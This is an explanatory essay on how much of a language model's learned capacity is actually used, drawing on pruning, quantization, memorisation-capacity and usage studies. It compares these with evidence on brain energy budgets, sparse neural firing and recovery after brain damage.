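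Removing a random half of the experts left Jha's model solving only 31.1% of HumanEval+. The apparent conflict with the Python experiment may arise because Jha removed whole experts and did not retrain, and because the two studies used different measures. Jha's randomly pruned model had a lower perplexity on code than the intact one (4.82 against 5.38), although it solved about a third as many problems. Michaud and colleagues measured only loss, so their randomly pruned models may have been worse at writing working programs than their losses would lead one to expect.

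Jha also tried keeping the experts that mattered much more for code than for general chat. The resulting model solved only 20.1% of HumanEval+ problems, fewer than the model whose experts were removed at random, because the rule discarded experts that matter for every kind of text. A coding model evidently needs much of what the full model uses for other tasks.

Some experts do specialise. In *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 paper on pruning with a few demonstrations, researchers removed experts that ranked among the top 128 in only one domain. Removing the maths experts lowered the score on a mathematics competition by 9.75 points, and removing the science experts lowered the score on a science test by 11.82. Scores in the other domains changed by at most 2.25 points, and some rose. By contrast, *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture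 of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that when experts were chosen using general text, about half could be removed without loss. The results were much the same for every subject, so much of the surplus may not be specific to any subject.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to each of nine text domains, in six models. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. This comparison, which was unclear from Kabakibo and colleagues' figures, shows that domains use partly different neurons. But chance would give an overlap of only about 6%, so domains also share many of their most important neurons. Neurons specific to one domain are concentrated in some experts, but those experts also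 contain neurons for other domains. Deleting whole experts will therefore usually remove neurons for more than one domain.

Averages also obscure the importance of a few parts that every task needs. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has over 6,000, gave a perplexity of 59.86 on encyclopaedia text, compared with 8.71 after removing three others.

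Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, may be a better way than pruning to find unused capacity. In Jha's comparison, the full Qwen model at roughly 3 bits per weight took up 17.1 gigabytes and solved 77.5% of MBPP+, while the half-sized pruned model at 8 bits took up 19.75 gigabytes and solved 72.8%. Pruning did better only when memory limits forced the full model below 3 bits per weight. Much of the capacity this model doesn't need for coding seems to be in the precision of its weights rather than in its experts.

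### Removing layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, so a model can still produce text with a layer missing. Researchers often remove the layers whose output most resembles their input, or the last layers. Removing these layers seems to do little harm on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank the given answers.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained the pruned models on answers written by the originals. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests where it had to write out an answer, such as mathematics and code. To give the pruned models an advantage, the researchers then retrained all of their weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,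 and tested them on more of the same. Llama rose from 0.9% of problems solved to 51.5%, against 79.3% before pruning. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 65.2%, against 89.4% originally, and Mistral-7B reached 11.3%, against 46.1%.

Removing a single layer from the middle of Llama often made the model get even the first token of the answer wrong for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, so the difficulty was not just in writing long answers. Removing one layer mostly left its summaries of news articles intact.

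Whether deep layers are needed depends on the model as well as the task. Removing some of Llama's deeper layers had little effect, while removing deeper layers from Qwen led to frequent mistakes in arithmetic. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, removing layers harmed performance across more of the network for mathematics than for common-sense questions. Even substantial retraining may not make up for lost depth. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a published model whose developers had removed half of the layers and then distilled it on about 94 billion tokens. After further training, it solved 23.9% of GSM8K, about half of what the full model solved. They treat this result as only suggestive because the developers had used a different procedure.

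### Removable, but not unused

A part of a model may be in use even if an engineer can remove it. Jha writes that half of the experts carried "capabilities the coding distribution never exercises", but the paper's own measurements make this doubtful. Jha also removed three-quarters of the experts, and the remaining model still solved 78.7% of HumanEval+. Yet when the intact model processed its own solutions to coding problems, the router gave 49–60% of its total weight to the experts that Jha later deleted, so they were clearly in use. The intact model relied on them hardly more for problems that the pruned model failed than for problems that the pruned model solved.

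A part of a model can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the right option scores higher than its closest rival, and the gap between them is the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 and each of 100 parts contributes 0.03 of it. An engineer could remove any 90 of them and the answer would still be right, but the margin would fall to 0.3, so a smaller disturbance could change the answer. Someone who measured only accuracy would class 90% of the parts as surplus, although all 100 contributed equally.

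Margins help predict what a model loses. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning, quantization and random noise. In every model, tasks with small margins tended to fail first (correlations of 0.58 to 0.73). Models also tended to lose their knowledge of a national capital sooner if it rarely appears alongside its country in a large collection of training text.

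Wang and Bagci mention a study of eleven compression methods that reached the opposite conclusion about rare knowledge, finding that knowledge about obscure subjects survived better than knowledge about popular ones. They think the results differ because what matters is how common the answer is, and that study grouped facts by the popularity of the subject in the question. Wang and Bagci's own results hold only for short answers. *ACE-Compression* (2026) supports their main point. In its Chinese-language tests of pruned models, knowledge about particular characters fell more steeply than broad academic knowledge.

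A benchmark can miss what a model loses when weights are removed. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in nine languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili, so an engineer who tested only in English could have concluded that half of the weights were unnecessary.

Many of the lost answers were still in the model. The original model had answered some Swahili questions correctly both with and without multiple-choice options. On 39% of these, the pruned model could still pick the right option but could no longer produce the answer. In such cases across all the languages, the first token of the right answer had typically slipped to third or fourth place in the model's ranking. On a smaller set of questions, Wen and colleagues found that pruning lowered the accuracy of the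 model's top answer from 46.9% to 37.8%. When they drew ten answers and counted a success if any was right, accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The removed weights had apparently helped keep the right answer in first place, though smaller models more often lost the ability to recognise it as well.

*On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested four models with experts chosen for biomedical work, to measure how well they did their tasks and how often they made things up. According to Jha, the study found that pruning can make a model less factually reliable even when its task scores stay the same.

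## How much of what a language model has learned is ever called on

Pruning shows what a model needs for a stated task, but not how much of its learning people use in practice (the exercised share). Working out that share would require an estimate of how much the model has learned and a record of what people ask it. Researchers have estimated in bits how much models learn, and companies that run chatbots have published studies of what people ask them.

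### Counting facts in bits

Identifying one university from 300 equally likely candidates takes log2 300, or about 8.2 bits. If a trained model gives the right university a probability of 1/2, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has learned about 7.2 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this reasoning to invented facts, because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge real text contains. They made up as many as 20 million people and gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. About 2.1 × 10^14 combinations are possible, so each person's details carry 47.6 bits. The researchers turned the details into short biographies and trained small language models on nothing else. Leaving aside a smaller term for learning the names, they then calculated

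bits per parameter = people × (47.6 − loss remaining per person) ÷ parameters

The loss, in bits, covers only the tokens that carry facts, so predicting a stock phrase such as "was born on" does not lower it.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether they were deep or wide. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit. After some fine-tuning, the models could answer direct questions about a person's birthday, so they had not just memorised the biographies word for word.

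Reducing the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the knowledge these models stored, but at 4 bits it fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. Jha's Qwen model, however, could still solve about as many Python exercises at roughly 3 bits per weight. Either the Qwen model stored less knowledge per weight, or those exercises require little of what it stores.

### Counting random strings

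*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses text with no meaning at all. The researchers trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One such token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. Nothing learned from one string helps to predict another, which means that any success at predicting the training strings must come from memory:

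memorisation = 704 × number of strings − total remaining loss in bits

Models memorised small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 35,700 strings. The headline figure is 3.6 bits per parameter, with averages of 3.51 for models that used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models that used 32-bit numbers.

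The gap between 2 and 3.6 probably comes mainly from what each method counts. In the biographies, a model also has to learn the sentences around the facts and how to get from a name to an employer, but Allen-Zhu and Li don't count either. In the random strings, every token counts, and the model only has to continue each string as it appeared in training.

Training length may also contribute. The models trained on random strings each processed about two billion strings, counting repeats, so a model with a set of 40,000 processed each string about 50,000 times. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more than 1,000 appearances would have raised their figure much.

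Neither number holds in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data method with very small transformers that had to memorise random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Real text, unlike random strings, has patterns. Morris and colleagues therefore separate unintended memorisation, which is information about particular training examples, from generalisation, which is information about how such text works. A model that completes a sum correctly may have memorised that sum or learned to add. Models they trained on web text memorised examples until they ran out of capacity. When trained on more text than that capacity could hold, the models memorised less about particular examples and predicted new text better.

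Large models train on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store at most one bit for every 520 tokens, so most of what it retains has to be useful for more than one passage.

### What a large model could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate contain 20.5 billion words in total.

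Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that an ordinary model stored 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture of 32 experts. If the same ratio applies to Mistral's 128 experts, the model could hold about 1.6 trillion bits, or 115 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter model. That would be enough for the six details of 34 billion people, about four times the world's population.

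Mistral Large 4 almost certainly holds much less knowledge than that. Few facts appear 1,000 times in the training data, and much of the data is of little value. In one experiment, useful facts appeared 100 times each, but seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk. The models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. At that rate, Mistral Large 4 would hold about 40 billion bits. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, raised the fraction stored from a twentieth to a half.

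Another estimate suggests that large models have less spare capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 could barely memorise them all. The plausible range for how much such a model knows is therefore very wide, and any estimate of the share it uses, if based on that range, would be just as uncertain.

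### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is one of the largest studies of requests. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories without anyone reading them, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers compared its classifications with people's on a public set of conversations. The sample leaves out business accounts, users who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in and anyone who had opted out of sharing data for training.

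By the end of the period, three broad topics accounted for about 77% of use: practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice (29%), writing (24%), and seeking information (24%). Over the whole period, computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages and mathematical calculation for 3%.

Anthropic publishes similar studies of its chatbot, Claude. The newest, the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), samples conversations continuously and sorts them by what Claude produced. Of more than 30 kinds of output, explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

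Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) matched a million conversations to a US government list of work tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on the Claude website in February 2026, down from 24% in November 2025, partly because programmers were moving to another Anthropic product. The January edition counted over 3,000 different tasks, so in November each task outside the top ten averaged about one conversation in 4,000.

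The mix also depends heavily on who is asking and when. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of conversations on the Claude website, clearly a far larger share than on ChatGPT, although the categories don't match exactly. Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. Someone who sampled only May could have concluded that much of what Claude has learned about tax returns goes unused.

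No published study seems to measure directly how much of a model's knowledge is used. The usage studies count categories of request, and a single category can cover a great deal of knowledge. One message about a recipe adds cooking to the list, even if nobody asks about the thousands of other dishes the model can describe. A request can also draw on knowledge that it doesn't mention, such as grammar.

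Perhaps the closest measure is in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which tracks how many of 53 capabilities each person has tried. After six months, users had tried twice as many as in their first 28 days. OpenAI reports only this relative growth, not what fraction of the 53 a typical person had used. The count is also cumulative, so some growth was to be expected even if people's habits hadn't changed.

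The company that runs a model could instead record which neurons are active over a year. But because of superposition, many facts could go unused even if every neuron was active.

### One person's questions and everyone's

A simple calculation shows how strongly the share of a model's knowledge that gets used depends on whose questions we count. Suppose a model knows a million facts, and people ask about each in proportion to 1/rank, so that the second most popular fact gets half as many questions as the first and the thousandth gets a thousandth as many. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this rule, though nobody has shown that questions to chatbots do.

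The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.4, so the chance that a question concerns the fact at rank r is 1/(14.4r). After q questions, the expected number of different facts that have come up at least once is

Σ [1 − (1 − 1/(14.4r))^q], added up over all ranks r

| Questions | Different facts asked about | Share of the million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 700 | 0.07% |
| 1 million | about 217,000 | 22% |
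| 10 million | about 763,000 | 76% |
| 100 million | about 999,900 | 99.99% |
| 1 billion | practically all | practically 100% |

One person who asks 1,000 questions, or about three a day for a year, needs less than 0.1% of the facts. About 70 of those questions concern the most popular fact. When all users ask a billion questions, even the least popular fact comes up about 70 times. ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and were seeking information in about a quarter of them. At that rate, they send a billion information-seeking messages in less than two days.

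The first user's history is a poor guide to what can be cut from the model. About 70% of that user's questions are about a fact that had not come up before in the year, so the history covers about 700 facts. If an engineer kept only those facts, there would be about a 63% chance that the next question concerned a deleted one.

The result for all users depends on two assumptions. The first is how many facts the model holds. Mistral Large 4 might hold up to 1.6 trillion bits, enough for 100 billion facts the size of a birth date, at 16 bits each. With that many facts and the same 1/rank rule, a billion questions would use only about 0.3% of them. A trillion questions, a little more than a year of ChatGPT messages at the 2025 rate, would use about 60%.

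The second assumption is how quickly interest falls off. If it fell with the square of the rank, a billion questions would call on only about 43,000 of the original million facts, or 4%. The published categories are much too coarse to show which rule is closer to the truth, because the rules differ over facts that almost nobody asks about.

### Abilities that seldom show

Usage records also don't capture abilities that a model has but rarely shows. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether this training teaches models new ways to reason or mostly brings out abilities they gained in pretraining but rarely used.

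Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, which has not had reinforcement learning, has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. Its average pass@1 is 1%, and its average pass@256 is 92%. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance on the first problem to 80% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 40%, while average pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can now solve only one of the two problems.

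Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose to the tens or hundreds. At k = 128, the base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points on one set. Results were similar in programming and in problems with images, where the researchers usually started from models that had already had some fine-tuning. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions with reasonable probability.

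Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, one of the mathematics competitions used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would score about 64% at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

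If these results are right, pretraining leaves a model with abilities that most users never see. Someone who asks once and gets a wrong answer cannot know that the hundredth attempt would have been right, and would need a way to recognise the right answer. Wen and colleagues similarly found that pruned models often still had the right answer but no longer ranked it first. Reinforcement learning makes some of this capacity usable, but Yue and colleagues found that much of the rest remains unused, since none of the six training methods they compared brought pass@1 close to the base model's pass@256. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

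*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, often from easy to hard. The order could plausibly matter because the model learns from its successes, and a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem will almost never succeed in a few dozen attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise that chance enough for learning to begin. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might do more.

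Part of the dispute is about how often a model must solve a problem to count as having the ability. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in two. The ability will look new to a researcher who samples the base model 1,024 times, but one who samples it ten million times would almost certainly find it there. With enough attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. Researchers can use pass@k to show that an ability was within practical reach before training, as Yue and colleagues did for many problems, but failure at any particular k can't show that the ability was absent.

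## How much of the brain is in use

Companies can count what people ask a chatbot, but nobody keeps a similar record of how a person uses their brain. The best-known figure, that people use only ten percent of their brains, is not based on any measurement. Neuroscientists have better evidence on how many neurons can be active at once and on what people can still do after losing part of the brain. They know much less about how much of what a brain has learned is ever used.

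### The ten-percent claim

The claim probably began with the psychologist William James, who worked with Boris Sidis in the 1890s on a theory of reserve mental energy. James told lecture audiences that people achieve only a fraction of their mental potential, which is plausible but isn't a claim about brain tissue. By 1929, an item in the *World Almanac* had put the fraction at about ten percent and attributed the figure to scientists and psychologists. In 1936, the broadcaster Lowell Thomas attributed the figure to James in his foreword to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

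Misreadings of neurology may have helped spread the idea that much of the brain goes unused. Early neurologists found that damage to some parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, had only subtle effects, and they wondered what those parts did. They also learned that the brain contains many glia, cells that seemed to do little except support neurons.

Several kinds of evidence contradict the claim that nine-tenths of the brain is unused. Damage to almost any part of the brain impairs some ability, which would be very unlikely if nine-tenths of it did nothing. Scans show some activity in every healthy region, even during sleep. Unused brain cells also tend to degenerate, so if nine-tenths of the brain were idle, autopsies of normal brains should show widespread decay, but they don't.

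Brain damage provides the most persuasive evidence against the claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Scans prove less than people often suppose, because each point in the image averages over many cells, so a region can look active while most of its neurons are silent. National Geographic's *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* discusses the claim alongside an estimate that only about one percent of the cortex's neurons can be active at once. That estimate doesn't support the claim, because it covers only the neurons active at one moment rather than all those used over time.

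### An energy budget for the cortex

The one-percent estimate comes from Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses. During a spike, sodium flows into the cell and potassium flows out. Molecular pumps then have to put both back, using ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Lennie worked out how much ATP the human cortex has available for spikes and divided it by the ATP that one spike uses:

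average rate = (ATP for pumps − ATP for resting cells) ÷ (number of neurons × ATP per spike)

Brain scans show how fast the cortex consumes glucose, and each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP. Drugs that disable the cells' ion pumps cut energy use by about half. Most of the energy the pumps use keeps cells electrically charged while they are not firing.

| Part of the budget | ATP molecules per minute |
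|---|---|
| The whole cortex | 3.4 × 10^21 |
| Pumps, about half of the total | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Keeping silent neurons and glia charged | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| Left for spikes | 3.9 × 10^20 |

To find what one spike costs, Lennie started from an analysis of rat neurons and scaled it up. An average human cortical neuron has about 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex and 17,500 synapses. A spike therefore has to recharge a large surface, and it also causes currents in thousands of receiving neurons. Lennie put the total at 2.4 billion ATP molecules, of which the pumps use 2.2 billion. (AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) treats the two figures as a small inconsistency, but the difference is the ATP that synapses use to release and recycle their chemical signals, which isn't part of the pumps' budget.)

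The cortex has about 19 billion of the brain's neurons. Dividing the available ATP among them gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or one spike every six seconds. Neurons engaged in a task fire much faster than that. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal, which is a rate of 50 per second. If every other neuron stayed completely silent, the budget would allow

0.16 ÷ 50 = 0.0032

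of the neurons to be strongly active, or about 1 in 312.

Local activity can be much higher, because the brain can direct energy to the regions that need it. The visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when people watch a rich, flickering pattern than when they are in the dark or have their eyes closed. Lennie calculated that this increase could supply enough energy for between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 of its neurons to send strong signals, depending on how much they fire at rest. But if 3% of neurons in each active region were sending strong signals, only about a tenth of the cortex could be this active at once.

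The budget is sensitive to small errors because the energy for spikes is what remains after a large subtraction. If the pumps used 60% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the average rate would almost double, to 0.30 spikes per second. At 40% it would fall to 0.02. Lennie's most generous assumptions, which all reduced the energy each spike uses or increased the energy available, gave 0.94 spikes per second. That is enough for strong signals in about 1 neuron in 53, or nearly 2%, compared with his best estimate of under 1%.

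### Squid, rats and people

Other researchers have objected that Lennie overestimated the energy that a spike uses. The rat analysis assumed that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs. Yu, Hill and McCormick (2012), in *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials*, trace this number to classic work on the giant axon of the squid at 18°C. In a cold axon, the channels that admit sodium are still open when those that release potassium open. The two flows partly cancel, so the pumps later have to reverse an exchange that did not contribute to the signal.

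Sodium channels close faster in a warm neuron. In a computer model of a cortical axon, Yu and colleagues found that sodium entry fell from about 4 times the minimum at 18°C to 1.41 times at 37°C. Earlier recordings from mammalian axons gave a figure of about 1.3. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues, 2010) likewise describes several mammalian neurons as close to the minimum, and the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the excess at 25%.

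Yu and colleagues conclude that a spike may use as little as a third of the energy researchers had calculated, which would allow neurons to fire at a significantly higher average rate. Zhou and Yu (2018), in *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding*, go further and call Lennie's estimate incorrect. Yu co-wrote both papers, so the later one adds little independent support.

The correction is sound, but it changes the answer less than this suggests. In Lennie's energy budget, carrying a spike through the neuron's own axon, branches and body uses only about 39% of the spike's energy. Another 52% is due to currents in the receiving neurons, which the squid figure doesn't affect. Reducing sodium entry from 4 times the minimum to 1.3 times lowers the pumps' total work per spike by about 29%. The estimated average rate then rises from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second, and the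 share of neurons that are strongly active rises from 1 in 312 to about 1 in 220. Even if carrying the spike through the neuron took no energy, that share would be only about 1 in 180.

Scaling from rats to people affects the estimate much more. Lennie assumed that a human neuron uses 3.3 times as much energy per spike as a rat's, and that keeping it charged takes 2.6 times as much. Without this scaling, his method would give about 1.6 spikes per second, ten times his estimate, and about 3% of neurons could be strongly active. Some scaling is clearly right, because human cortical neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than those of rats.

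Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. This fits Lennie's view if each human spike uses more energy and human neurons fire less often to compensate. But the finding would also make sense if human neurons use about as much energy per spike as a rat's and fire about as often, so total energy use alone can't show which explanation is right.

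AI Impacts calculates that even if nearly all of the cortex's energy went on signalling, neurons would still average only about 1.3 spikes per second, about eight times Lennie's rate. If each spike also used 29% less energy, the average would be about 1.8, which would allow strong signals in just under 4% of neurons. The true share is probably between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent.

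### One spike a second

Recent papers often give an average of about one spike per second. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, show a simple way to get this figure for the whole brain:

10 watts = R × 10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses per neuron × 10^−14 joules per synapse per spike

The calculation gives an average rate, R, of one spike per second. It rounds most quantities to the nearest power of ten, so the answer could easily be several times too high or too low. It is also another energy estimate, not a measurement of how often neurons fire, so it doesn't independently confirm the energy argument.

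The brain has been described as 99.9% sparse because, at an average of one spike per second, only 0.1% of neurons fire in a given millisecond. At the same average rate, 2% of neurons could be sending strong signals at 50 spikes per second while the rest stayed silent. If neurons instead fired at random with equal average rates, 63% would fire at least once in any given second. The active share of a brain therefore depends on the time window and the definition of "active", much as the active share of a language model depends on which outputs count as zero.

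This may explain an apparent disagreement about which share would be best. Having more neurons active allows more distinct patterns, but it also uses more energy. Out of 100 neurons, there are 100 ways to choose one active neuron and about 10^29 ways to choose 50. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, looked for the share that maximises

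[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] ÷ (1 + rp)

Here p is the active share, and r is the extra energy an active neuron uses, as a multiple of the energy a silent one uses. The top line measures how many patterns are possible, and the bottom line measures the energy. An estimated r of 1.3 to 2.1 makes the best share 30–40%. Lennie, citing an earlier analysis of the same kind, gives about 3%.

Wang and colleagues assume that an active neuron fires only three or four times per second, a rate they took from the retinas of chicks. Lennie assumes 50 times per second, which makes r more than 100. The two estimates differ much less in the average firing rate across all neurons than in the share of neurons that are active. If 35% of neurons fire at 3.5 spikes per second, the average is 1.2, and if 3% fire at 50, it is 1.5. Wang and colleagues also assume ten glia for every neuron, whereas Lennie's counts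 for the cortex give about one, so their 35% is weak evidence about people. Both calculations concern the most efficient share of neurons to have active, and Lennie doubts that the whole cortex has enough energy for even 3%.

### A resting brain is not idle

Hard thinking doesn't raise the brain's energy use much, though we might expect it to when the active share is so small. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, notes that the brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses 20% of the body's energy, and that a task often adds less than 5% to the brain's baseline use. The 50% jump in the visual cortex comes from comparing darkness with intense stimulation, a much larger change than most tasks involve.

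Some regions even become less active when a person starts a task. An analysis of nine scanning studies with 134 participants found a network of regions whose activity fell during many different tasks that demanded attention. Researchers now call it the default mode network. Activity in the regions within this and other networks continues to rise and fall together during sleep and under anaesthesia, so daydreaming probably isn't the main cause of this pattern. Raichle suggests that the brain is constantly interpreting what it receives and preparing for what may come next.

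But high energy use doesn't show that all of this activity is useful. Raichle warns that much of the cortex's continuing electrical activity is too weak to cause a spike, and that cells also use energy to replace proteins, some of which last only minutes or hours. By Lennie's figures, spikes and their direct effects account for only about 15% of the cortex's energy use. The cortex would use the other 85% even if no neuron ever fired, and one spike uses about as much energy as keeping a silent neuron charged for three seconds.

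Estimates for rodents differ sharply. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, describes an early budget for the rat cortex in which spikes used 47% of the energy and the resulting currents in receiving neurons used 34%. A later budget, summarised in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, excludes routine cell maintenance and attributes about 20% to spikes and 50% to those currents. If human brains use energy in similar proportions, keeping neurons silent saves much more energy than Lennie thought. Either way, unused neurons need energy to stay alive, whereas an expert that a language model skips takes up memory but does no computation.

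### Living with half a brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children later walk, hold conversations and go to school. They usually have lasting weakness on the opposite side of the body, especially in the hand, and can't see half of their field of view. Half of the cortex can therefore support conversation, but not everything a whole brain does.

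The operation resembles pruning a language model and then retraining it. The remaining hemisphere has years to take over lost functions, and it may have started before surgery because the removed hemisphere was already diseased. Age also matters a great deal, as an adult who suddenly loses much of the left hemisphere to a stroke often has lasting trouble with language. The children's outcomes show how much brain a person can manage with after relearning, but an adult may need far more to do the same tasks without relearning.

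*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay about training AI systems, uses such cases to ask why human brains have so many more connections than they seem to need. It acknowledges that the loss has to come early in development. It also cites Protzko and Colom (2021) for the claim that it is surprisingly hard to find brain lesions that lower IQ rather than particular abilities.

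IQ is an insensitive measure of brain damage because it combines many abilities. Suppose an IQ test has ten equally weighted parts, and scores on any two parts have a correlation of 0.5. If a lesion lowers an average person's score on one part by two standard deviations, they fall into the bottom 3% on that ability, but their IQ falls by only about four points. Some people with frontal lobe damage have normal IQ scores but cannot organise an ordinary day. Pruned language models can likewise still pass multiple-choice tests despite a serious loss of ability.

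The most dramatic cases involve hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid in the cavities inside the brain. Roger Lewin's 1980 *Science* article "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?" described the work of John Lorber in Sheffield. One of Lorber's cases was a student with an IQ of 126 and a degree in mathematics, whose scans appeared to show hardly any cortex. People still cite the case as proof that most of the brain is unnecessary.

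Critics reply that the student's brain tissue was probably compressed, not missing. Fluid that builds up slowly can push the brain outwards against the skull, leaving a thin layer that contains many more cells than its thickness suggests. Even without compression, an outer layer only 1 centimetre thick contains 37% of the volume of a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres. The scans showed where the tissue was but not how many neurons it contained. The student's abilities are therefore poor evidence about how many neurons a brain needs, though they are good evidence that it can work in a very unusual shape.

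### Neurons that rarely fire

To measure how much of the brain a person uses, researchers would have to record the same neurons for months, across everything the person does. Most recordings are much shorter and cover a tiny part of the brain.

Shoham and colleagues argued in 2006 that the brain may contain a large population of neurons that hardly ever fire. A metal electrode in the cortex detects a neuron by its spikes. Neurons are packed so densely that many more should be within the electrode's range than usually appear in recordings. If the missing neurons are silent, researchers who average over the neurons they detect will greatly overestimate how active the brain is. Lennie made a similar point about the visual cortex, where neurons that fire spontaneously are easy to find and so probably appear too often in published studies.

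The neurons missing from a recording may not all be silent. An electrode can damage cells near its tip, and software may fail to separate the spikes of neurons that produce similar signals. Methods that locate neurons by sight or touch, rather than by their spikes, reduce this bias but can't show that a neuron never fires. A neuron that fires at random once every half hour, on average, has a 72% chance of being silent throughout a ten-minute recording, yet it fires about 17,500 times a year.

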